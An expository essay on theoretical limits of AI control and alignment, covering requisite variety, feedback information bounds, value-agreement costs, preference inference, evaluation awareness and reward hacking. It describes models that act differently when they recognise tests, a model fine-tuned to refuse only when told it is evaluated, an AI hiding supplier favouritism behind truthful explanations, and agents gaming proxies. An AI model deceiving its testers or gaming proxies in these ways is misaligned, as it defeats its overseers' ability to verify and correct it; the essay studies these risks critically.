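Neither response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Ashby requires this of the table, and the law depends on it. Whatever their strategy, the second player must use one of the two responses for at least four of the eight disturbances, so at least four different outcomes always remain possible. Answering disturbances 1 to 4 with A and the others with B leaves exactly four, a to d.

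By the same argument, a player with r responses to d disturbances is left with at least d/r outcomes. To force a single outcome, the player needs at least as many responses as disturbances.

Ashby's condition often fails. If a third response always led to outcome a, the player could ignore the disturbances. A driver can respond to dozens of different faults in the same way, by pulling over and stopping. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes an organism whose blind moves normally bring it to a favourable place, so it escapes dangers without telling them apart.

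The law assumes that the second player, the controller, sees every disturbance and always responds in time. Brcic and Yampolskiy therefore list it as proven "under perfect information and infinite speed". A real controller may miss disturbances or respond too late, and so do worse than the law allows.

### What a bit of feedback is worth

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd measure how much a controller gains by observing the system. An *open-loop* controller acts without observing the system's present state, while a *closed-loop* controller uses feedback from the system.

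They measure uncertainty about the state X by its *entropy*,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of state x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely states have 3 bits, and a state known for certain has 0. The *mutual information* between the system and the controller C is

I(X;C) = H(X) + H(C) − H(X,C),

where H(X,C) is the entropy of the pair. It is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Touchette and Lloyd prove that the reduction in entropy ΔH satisfies

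ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

Each bit of information about the system lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could without observing the system.

In their simplest example, the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without feedback, neither action helps, because the bit is just as uncertain afterwards. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 to 0, which removes the whole bit of entropy. If its sensor is right only 90% of the time, the reading carries about 0.53 bits of information. Flipping the bit whenever the sensor reads 1 then gives 0 in 90% of cases, which leaves about 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, the most the theorem allows.

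The same calculation gives the result for the table above. Eight equally likely disturbances have 3 bits of entropy. Each response only reorders the outcomes, and a choice between two responses can carry at most 1 bit of information. The outcomes therefore have at least 2 bits of entropy, the same as four equally likely outcomes.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains that the theorem's open-loop term is the largest entropy reduction possible across all starting distributions, not just the system's actual one. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of four states. One action sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and keeps 3 and 4 separate from it and from each other. A second action sends 3 and 4 to state 1 and keeps 1 and 2 separate in the same way. Without information about the state, either action lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller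 that learns which pair the state belongs to, which is one bit, can always reach state 1 and so removes 2 bits. That is more than the sum of the one bit it learned and the 0.5 bits that either action removes alone. The theorem still holds because the first action removes a full bit when the system is equally likely to start in state 1 or 2. The open-loop term is therefore 1 bit, and the limit is 2 bits.

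A controller constantly needs new information if the system it controls amplifies small errors. If every available action doubles the range of positions the system might be in, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep that range from growing. Touchette and Lloyd derive this for chaotic systems. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a related limit in living cells, where the number of signalling events restricts how steady a cell can keep its supply of a molecule.

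Low entropy does not mean good control, however. A thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F leaves almost no uncertainty about the temperature.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

The theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves much less than the claim people often cite it for, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

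In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

The proof considers a regulator that, in some state, chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. This regulator isn't optimal, because it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more likely overall. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between responses that lead to the same outcome, and always using one of them would work equally well.

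*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* works through a case with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them gets its usual outcome with probability 5/6 and another with probability 1/6, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. Without the coin toss, it always gets the usual outcome and the entropy is zero.

This does not require the regulator to represent the system internally. If one response gives the same outcome in every state, a regulator that always makes that response is optimal and as simple as possible, yet its behaviour carries no information about the system. The researcher John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, considers the claim false if "model" means something that reconstructs the system's variables. His modified theorem gives conditions under which an optimal regulator must build such a model.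 Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must model its surroundings to regulate them well, which goes beyond what they proved.

Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the theorem covers only optimal regulators, while a regulator that is merely good enough may work differently.

### Do these laws make advanced AI uncontrollable?

According to Principia Cybernetica, a controller can control a system only to the extent that it has enough internal variety to represent that system. The controller needs only enough variety for the distinctions it has to make, which may be few, so this requirement does not imply that people cannot control an AI more complex than they are.

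In the table with eight disturbances, suppose outcomes a to d are acceptable and e to h are harmful. Two responses are then enough to avoid harm every time. The second player needs more responses only if the goal is one exact outcome. People who only want to rule out certain actions by an AI therefore have the easier task. Entropy doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts harmless variation as much as harmful variation. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis to other cost functions, provided they are convex.

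The controller can also use tools. Someone who sets a thermostat chooses one number, and the device makes thousands of adjustments. For AI, the tools might be monitoring software or other AI systems, and their responses count toward what the law requires, along with those of the people in charge. But the tools have to be trustworthy, and if the monitor is a powerful AI, its operators face the same problem in controlling it.

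Finally, the players in Ashby's game can't change the table of outcomes, but AI developers determine much of theirs. They can remove some of the disturbances by withholding network access. They can also add an off switch, which has the same outcome whatever the AI was doing, as long as the AI can't interfere with it.

The information people need may also be very hard to get even when there is little of it. Suppose that 1% of the actions an AI proposes are harmful, and an overseer approves or blocks each one. A perfect verdict carries only about 0.08 bits per action on average. An overseer who reads a long plan takes in thousands of bits, but these may not include the one fact that shows the plan is harmful. If the AI conceals what it is doing, the overseer is worse off than Ashby's second player, who always sees the first player's move.

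Control also depends on when information arrives. Conant and Ashby compare two ways in which a cow keeps its blood warm. A centre in its brain triggers more heat only after the blood has cooled, while nerves in the skin detect cold air and trigger the heating before the blood cools. Overseers who wait for bad results are like the first mechanism, so they act too late to prevent a harm that they can't reverse.

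### The cost of reaching agreement

To tell harmful outcomes from harmless ones, an AI needs information about what people want. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats this as a problem of communication, in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they agree. The revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), uses these quantities:

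- M is the number of objectives. Each objective gives every state of a task a score between 0 and 1.
- N is the number of agents, including people.
- D is the number of states a task can be in.
- ε is the largest difference between two agents' expected scores that still counts as agreement.
- δ is the probability with which agreement may fail.

The agents agree if, for every objective f and every pair of agents i and k,

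Pr(|Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ[f] is the score that agent i expects, given what it knows by then. If ε is 0.1, a person who expects a plan to score 0.6 for safety does not agree with an AI that expects 0.8.

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational agents with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly disagree. Nayebi lets the priors differ, which makes agreement harder. His agents are otherwise ideal, since they are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact.

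Even so, he proves that for some objectives and priors, any method needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. The logarithm is there because stating a number between 0 and 1 to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits. The N² comes from adding up the cost over pairs of agents, and it might be smaller if one message can inform everybody at once. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of his work, plays down this factor for another reason. People mostly need AI systems to agree with them, not with each other, so the cost would grow with N instead of N².

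The analysis assumes ideal agents but worst-case objectives and priors. Ten objectives that all depend on one quantity may require little more information than a single objective.

Nayebi also proves that ideal agents can always reach agreement, using at most on the order of

M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The first term covers the messages that bring the agents to a common prior, and the second covers the rest of the conversation. With ε and δ both at 0.1 and the unknown constant factors left out, the two formulas grow as follows:

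| Objectives | Agents | States | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (messages) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 13 | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 133 | 1.3 billion |
| 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 53 | 164 million |
| 1 | 2 | 1 billion | 13 | 4 billion |

The gap between the last two columns is enormous, so the general theorems leave the amount of communication actually needed largely unknown. Nayebi narrows the gap for a class of methods in which the agents first establish a common prior and each bit of a message can shift beliefs only by a limited factor. For these methods, the lower bound also grows in proportion to D.

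### Agents with limited computing power

Real agents can't calculate their expectations exactly, so Nayebi assumes they estimate them by sampling. His upper bound on the time then grows exponentially with D. He gives an example with two agents, one objective, a common prior, and ε and δ both at 1/2. If the agents must also be nearly indistinguishable from perfect reasoners, the bound is a number with about 19 trillion digits, compared with 80 digits for the number of atoms in the universe.

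This is an upper bound for one method, so it does not show that agreement requires that much. Two people scoring a plan between 0 and 1 will usually come within half a point of each other after a short conversation.

Nayebi proves an exponential lower bound for methods that rely on this kind of sampling. The proof uses two agents whose priors differ by an amount that shrinks exponentially as D grows. The agents need on the order of a billion samples to detect a difference of one in a billion. From this he concludes that reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through behaviour that people didn't want, is "globally inevitable" when the set of states is large.

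That conclusion is too strong, because the proof shows only that sampling can miss a rare case, not that an AI will find and exploit it. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a difference of one in a billion between the priors changes the expected score by at most one billionth. By the definition above, the two agents already agree unless one of them learns that the rare case has come up. The result matters more when an objective gives rare events extra weight, which Nayebi's framework allows. It also shows that agreement about averages can hide a disagreement about a rare catastrophe.

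### Fewer objectives and fewer states

Nayebi concludes that developers should choose a small set of values that people can agree on for the task, rather than try to encode all human values. For example, a coding agent has to write working, well-documented code but doesn't have to resolve questions of moral philosophy. For more general use, he suggests the five ranked objectives from his work on shutdown. He also concludes that developers should concentrate their tests on the states where mistakes would be dangerous, rather than try to cover every state evenly.

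The second recommendation is sensible whether or not one accepts the framework, since deliberately searching for dangerous cases avoids waiting for them to turn up in random samples.

The general lower bound is prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, so it is a weak argument for having fewer of them. For one person and one AI to agree on 1,000 objectives to within 0.01, the bound is about 27,000 bits, again without the constant factor, which is about a page of plain text. The number of objectives could be astronomical if, for example, every state needed its own, since a task described by 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states.

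A reader of Nayebi's summary objected that a model may already have learned most of human values from its training text, so people would only have to point to them. Nayebi replied that building such a pointer requires resolving the same ambiguity during training, and that the bound applies at whatever stage developers supply the bits. The reader answered that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Both are right, but the reader's point matters more in practice because the theorem counts all bits equally, however hard they are to obtain.

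### Does alignment need agreement?

Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for ideal agents, alignment can only be harder in practice. This assumes that an aligned AI has to agree with people. A decorator who expects a client to regret orange wallpaper may still hang it. Their expected scores for the wallpaper differ by far more than any reasonable ε, yet the decorator has done what the client wanted. Nayebi points out that his objectives can also represent which action is best, so that agents need to agree only on what to do. But the decorator also disagrees about which action is best, and hangs the wallpaper because he accepts that the choice belongs to the client.

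Agreement is not sufficient either. The definition does not depend on who changed their mind, so an AI that persuaded everyone of its own mistaken view would satisfy it. An AI might also agree with people that an action is bad and still take it.

An AI that defers like the decorator needs very few messages, since a yes or no takes one bit. But the client has to choose well without the decorator's experience. When an AI proposes a plan that nobody else can understand, a person's yes or no may well be wrong.

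## Inferring objectives from behaviour

An AI can also learn what people want by watching what they do. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Designers usually assume that people choose the best option, or that they choose better options more often and make random errors. But many human errors are systematic, such as putting things off and misjudging risks. An algorithm that treats a systematic error as a preference will learn the wrong reward, and an AI will do more harm the harder it pursues that reward.

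Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how well the person chooses. They describe the person by a reward function R, which scores actions between −1 and 1, and a *planner* p, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They make the observer's task much easier by assuming it already knows the whole policy, and so can predict what the person would do in any situation.

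### Four explanations for a piece of cake

Suppose Maria can have cake or fruit after lunch, and always takes the cake. At least four pairs of planner and reward explain this:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What a helpful robot should bring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-rational: takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Fruit |
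| Habit: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Tempted: overrates immediate pleasure | 0.5 | 1 | Fruit |

Offering Maria other desserts doesn't help identify her reward. A rational planner with reward R and an anti-rational planner with reward −R agree on every menu, because the dessert with the highest score under R has the lowest under −R. A habit planner can also list what she takes from each menu. It ignores the reward, so every reward function is compatible with every policy. Maria's reward is therefore *unidentifiable*, meaning that no amount of the available data can determine it, because different rewards produce the same data.

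Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless because it doesn't change the agent's choices. Several rewards may also explain a rational agent's behaviour in one environment. Observing the agent in enough environments shows which of them is right, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

They measure the possible cost as *regret*, the reward that a robot loses by following policy π instead of the best policy for the person's true reward R:

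Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R),

where V*(R) is the expected total reward under the best policy and V^π(R) the expected total under π. By a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, for any policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible.

In the canteen, the largest regret is 2, for bringing a dessert worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A robot that always brings cake could incur this regret. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to at most 1, and no strategy has a lower worst case, but it uses none of the robot's information about Maria. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a robot with a sensible guess will usually do this badly.

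### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

An anti-rational Maria sounds absurd. Scientists always have many explanations for the same data, and they get by with a preference for simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy. A program for a compatible pair is therefore almost a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
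2. Given the policy, a few more instructions produce a habit planner with a reward of zero. A few also produce a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a tailor-made reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.
3. These *degenerate* pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
4. An accurate account of a person's values and biases contains information that is not in the policy, so it is longer.

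The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner has to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds after hearing an argument, so any account of Maria's biases depends partly on the judgement of whoever wrote it.

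If the conjecture is true, simplicity favours the wrong explanation. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an accurate account that is 100 bits longer than the habit account starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely. Observing more behaviour can't change that ratio, because both accounts predict the same behaviour.

Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't reliably separate a reward from its opposite. Negating both the planner and the reward makes a program only slightly longer, so "Maria likes cake and chooses well" is about as simple as "Maria dislikes cake and chooses badly."

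Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time doesn't exclude the habit planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex does exclude it, but still allows a pair that uses habit in some situations and a tailor-made reward in others. One could also invent a programming language in which the accurate pair has the shortest description, but one would have to know that pair already.

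### Normative assumptions

The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about the reward or the planner, which nobody can derive from observation alone. Examples are assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake.

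The weak assumption that people usually do better than chance by their own standards is enough to rule out that Maria is anti-rational. But she could still have the tailor-made reward, by which everything she does is perfect. To exclude that, the observer has to assume that she makes mistakes and have some idea which of her choices are mistakes.

A natural assumption is that a choice she later regrets was probably a mistake. Without such an assumption, asking her doesn't help, because what she says is also behaviour. A habit planner can include the habit of saying "I wish I'd had the fruit" every afternoon. Her words become evidence once the observer assumes that she usually means them, which is much easier to believe than most assumptions about her planner.

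The same ambiguity arises when an AI influences people. Suppose it shows Maria advertisements and she starts buying cake twice a day. Her behaviour could mean that she now values cake more, or that the advertisements have overridden her judgement and her reward is the same as before. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that an AI that maximises the reward of a less than fully rational person can gain by taking over her decisions. They acknowledge that their framework does not yet include self-determination, which most people would object to losing.

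### Known errors and richer data

One reply is that psychologists already know a lot about human error. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, developed methods that infer both a person's preferences and particular biases, such as short-sighted planning.

Suppose a slice of cake gives Maria 6 points of pleasure, while fruit gives her 2 points now and an unknown health benefit of L points later. She takes the cake. When the canteen serves a smaller slice worth 4 points, she takes the fruit. What this reveals depends on how much weight she gives to later benefits:

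| Weight on later benefits | What her choices imply | Better choice on the first day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | L is between 2 and 4 | Cake |
| Half | L is between 4 and 8 | Fruit |

An observer who knows that Maria gives later benefits half their proper weight can work out that fruit would have been better for her, while one who wrongly assumes that she is rational concludes the opposite. Observing more choices of this kind would narrow the range for L, but the observer still couldn't tell which row is right, because Maria would make the same choices whether a benefit was worth 5 points at half weight or 2.5 points at full weight.

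Knowing the error solves the problem, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere else. Psychological experiments can provide some of it, though they rely on their own normative assumptions, such as that subjects prefer more money to less. A method that Armstrong and Mindermann call promising starts with a planner that makes random errors, then adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Its normative assumption is that the true planner is not too far from the starting point.

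### How much ambiguity an application can tolerate

Other researchers assume the planner is known and study the remaining ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models a data source as a function f from reward functions to data. If the true reward is R*, the learner sees only f(R*), so even with infinite data it can't distinguish R* from other rewards that f maps to the same data. The reward is *partially identifiable* if the data exclude some rewards but leave more than one.

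*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that ambiguity about the reward does no harm if all the rewards consistent with the data lead to the same outcome. It compares how much ambiguity various data sources leave with how much different applications can tolerate.

For example, suppose a robot knows only that Maria prefers cake to fruit and fruit to nothing. That is enough if it simply has to bring her one of the desserts on the counter. It is not enough if the counter has only fruit and the robot could instead go to a shop that has cake half the time and otherwise nothing. If cake is worth 10 points, fruit 9 and nothing 0, it should bring the fruit. If fruit is worth only 1, it should go to the shop, which is worth 5 on average. (When rankings come from many people, even the group's total welfare may be unidentifiable.)

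Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much such ambiguity can reduce performance. They propose choosing the option that does best under the worst-case reward consistent with the data. By that rule the robot goes to the shop, because the fruit might be worth almost nothing.

Planning for the worst-case reward doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If the human's planner is completely unknown, every reward fits the data, so the robot's plan doesn't depend on what it has observed. The approach becomes useful once normative assumptions have excluded most of the rewards.

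### When a model can recognise a test

People have a similar problem when they try to find out what an AI is pursuing, though they may not need to know its reward. If they knew its whole policy, they could see whether it ever does harm, but in practice they see only how it behaves in tests.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about what such tests can establish. It uses these terms:

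- An *evaluation regime* E is a testing procedure that covers a finite set of possible conversations.
- An *alignment hypothesis* θ specifies how the AI behaves in every conversation, tested or not. It gives the probability π_θ(a | h, z) of each action a, given the conversation so far, h, and a signal z.
- The signal z is anything the AI can observe that correlates with the test, such as the wording of a prompt. An AI is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on such a signal.
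- Two hypotheses are *behaviourally equivalent* under E if they assign the same probability to every possible set of test results.

Santos-Grueiro assumes that the tests cover only finitely many conversations, that the AI's behaviour may depend on z, and that two hypotheses agree on every tested conversation but disagree on some others. According to the theorem, no test under E can tell these two hypotheses apart. The proof multiplies the probabilities of all the steps in a test conversation. Each step, whether the tester's or the AI's, has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the products are equal.

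The third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. The proof also hardly depends on evaluation awareness, because a model that misbehaves only when somebody mentions one rare word would also pass any test that leaves out that word.

Testers normally check for rare failures by drawing test cases at random from real use. If a model passes 3,000 such tests, they can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Evaluation awareness undermines this calculation, since the model may have passed only because it recognised the tests.

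Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross lava by a bridge. The bridge always has guardrails in the tests but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

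He also derives a more encouraging result. Let I be the mutual information between what the AI observes and whether it is in a test, measured in natural units (a bit is about 0.69 of these). Then the probability of any kind of action can differ between tests and deployment by at most

√(2I).

If the AI's observations carry only 0.01 bits of information about whether it is in a test, the probability of any given behaviour can differ by at most about 12 percentage points between tests and real use. Developers can therefore limit the problem by making tests resemble real use. But a much smaller difference could still separate a model that never does something catastrophic from one that occasionally does.

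### Do current models meet these assumptions?

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 1,500 examples to show that a language model can behave this way. The model learned to output a label meaning "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and a label meaning "comply" when told that it was deployed. It output the correct label for every new request.

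When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It usually produced neither label, and it recognised just one of the 1,440 reworded deployment announcements. He takes this as further evidence that testers can learn little about the underlying policy from test results. But a tester who varied the wording would have noticed something odd. Santos-Grueiro trained the model to switch, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a switch.

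There is stronger evidence that ordinary models can recognise tests than that they act differently when they do. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each company scored highest among that company's models, so later models may well do better.

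Li and colleagues measure only this ability, not whether models use it. They cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness, which changed how safely the model behaved. In contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being in a test have little effect on what they do. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap above 1% in only 5 of 25 models. A compliance gap is a difference, in either direction, between how often a model complies with requests when it believes someone is observing its answers and how often it complies when it doesn't.

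So current models clearly have the signal z, and some of them act on it. None of this shows that a deployed model is hiding a harmful objective. But the small compliance gaps are only partly reassuring, because a model that recognised both the "observed" and the "unobserved" version of an experiment as tests would show no gap either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

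### How much bad behaviour can an explanation excuse?

Testers could also ask an AI to explain its decisions. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that this gives a dishonest AI an advantage, which they call the "unfairness of explainability". They distinguish a decision maker, an explainer and a verifier who can veto the decision. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The only perfectly accurate explanation of a decision is the entire computation that produced it.
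2. The verifier can't check that computation, or an explanation wouldn't be necessary, so the explainer has to simplify.
3. Many simplified explanations fit the same decision, and some make a harmful decision look harmless.
4. Without further assumptions, the verifier can't tell which of them is true.

They add that a dishonest decision maker gains more the better it can predict the verifier and the explainer. If it writes its own explanations, it can choose the decision and the explanation together instead of having to guess what somebody else will say.

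Suppose an AI buys supplies for a company and secretly favours supplier A. Whenever A is cheapest, the AI can truthfully say that it chose the cheapest supplier. The verifier could check this explanation against other purchases, since an AI that always buys from the cheapest supplier should buy from supplier B when B is cheapest. But an AI that favours A only when A ties for the lowest price would also pass that check.

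Brcic and Yampolskiy call their proof a sketch, and it has gaps. They don't say exactly when an explanation counts as consistent with a decision, and they consider single decisions more than long records of decisions, which fit far fewer explanations. They also assume, rather than show, that the AI is dishonest.

They leave open how many harmful decisions can be consistent with a plausible explanation, and how this number depends on the complexity of the explanations the verifier accepts. They expect the room for abuse to grow with the difference in complexity between the explanation and the real process. Accepting explanations that involve chance would allow more abuse. For example, the rule "it always buys from the cheapest supplier" allows favouritism only when prices are tied, but "it buys from the cheapest supplier 95% of the time" allows 50 corrupt purchases in every 1,000. A verifier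 can therefore limit the damage by insisting on strict explanations, but may then have to veto some good decisions that no strict rule explains.

### What access to a model's internals adds

Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies to testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs. Testers who can also record its internal activity can distinguish two hypotheses under which the model produces the same answers in different ways. He does not claim that current tools are good enough to guarantee this.

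Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob is playing as if his were even stronger. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and is relying on her cards, or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, believes from his manner that he will win, and wants to flatter him by losing. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, we could read its code to see whether the decision depended on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. But this works only if a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability, and brains and neural networks don't come with labelled variables.

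Heidari and colleagues found that a model's internal activity can contain information that its answers don't. In each of six open-weight models, a simple measurement of internal activity separated test prompts from ordinary chats, scoring above 0.7 on the scale Li and colleagues use. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers didn't indicate that it had recognised a test. The measurement was also a poor predictor of which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. When the researchers shifted the internal activity towards the pattern seen on test prompts, most of the models they tried mentioned tests more often, so what the measurement picks up can affect behaviour.

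The experiment does not show what the models normally do with this information. Part of the separation may also come from style and topic, which differ between benchmark questions and ordinary chats. A detector for harmful objectives would be even harder to validate, because researchers would need models already known to have such objectives.

A complete record of a model's computation would be the perfectly accurate explanation that Brcic and Yampolskiy describe, which no person could check. Researchers have to simplify the record, so they again have to choose between explanations that fit. But it would be harder for a dishonest model to fool a separate interpretability tool than a person reading the model's own account, because the model would have to predict what the tool would report. Developers could lose this advantage if they trained the model until the tool stopped reporting problems,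 since that might only teach the model to avoid detection.

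## Optimising a proxy for what people want

Training a model until a monitoring tool stops reporting problems turns the tool's report into a *proxy*, a measurable objective used in place of the one people care about. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) states Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as the claim that most measures of success stop being good measures once they become targets. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points and losing every race.

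Goodhart's law is a maxim rather than a theorem, and it doesn't predict when a measure will fail or how badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of the law, which tend to appear in a fixed order as optimisation becomes more powerful. Suppose a school uses the number of books in a child's home as a proxy for how well the child reads.

- *Regressional*: the children with the most books read well on average, but not as exceptionally well as their book counts suggest.
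- *Causal*: giving a child books doesn't by itself make the child a better reader.
- *Extremal*: a home with 20,000 books may belong to a book dealer, so the usual relationship no longer holds.
- *Adversarial*: if the school admits children by this measure, parents will buy books.

Optimising a proxy can raise true value at first and then lower it. Suppose two goods share a budget of 100, and true value is the sum of the square roots of their amounts. The proxy counts only the first good.

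| Spending on the two goods | Proxy | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 / 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 / 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 10 |

Raising the proxy from 20 to 50 also raises true value, but raising it further to 100 lowers true value from about 14.1 to 10.

### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force tradeoffs between them. A robot gradually changes the world to maximise a proxy that counts only some of them.

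Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one weren't, the robot could lower it a little further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The last row of the table shows this final state, where the damage is limited because spending on the second good can't fall below zero.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which true value ends up below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The first is that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of true value, the set of feasible states with at least that value must be closed and bounded.) This typically holds when each extra unit of a good adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, than the one before. The second condition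 is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. A company's savings might meet this condition, since they can turn into debt.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. True value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only the sum of the first two reaches about 7.1 of each and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. They describe this as a case of their second theorem, but the total falls no further than this. Because the limit applies to squares, a negative value uses up as much of it as a positive one, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero.

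### When can a higher score never mean a worse result?

Both theorems assume that the robot optimises the proxy as far as it can. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop this assumption and ask whether any improvement in the proxy could make things worse. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

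J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there are no such policies, the functions are *unhackable*, so raising one can never lower the other, though it may leave it unchanged.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, and ignores the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot only chooses which set of rooms to clean.

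That changes if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen with 90% probability, and otherwise doing nothing, scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.8 on the true reward. The two functions therefore rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens once every stochastic policy is available, unless one reward function is constant or the two rank all policies identically. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.) The argument is simplest for a robot that can toss a coin at the start and then stick with one of two plans:

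1. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
2. A biased coin that chooses between these two policies can produce any expected reward between the best and the worst.
3. Under the first reward function, any other policy π is therefore exactly as good as a coin with some probability α of choosing the best policy. Under the second, π is as good as a coin with some probability β.
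4. If α and β differ, a coin with a probability halfway between them is better than π under one function and worse under the other, which contradicts the first step.
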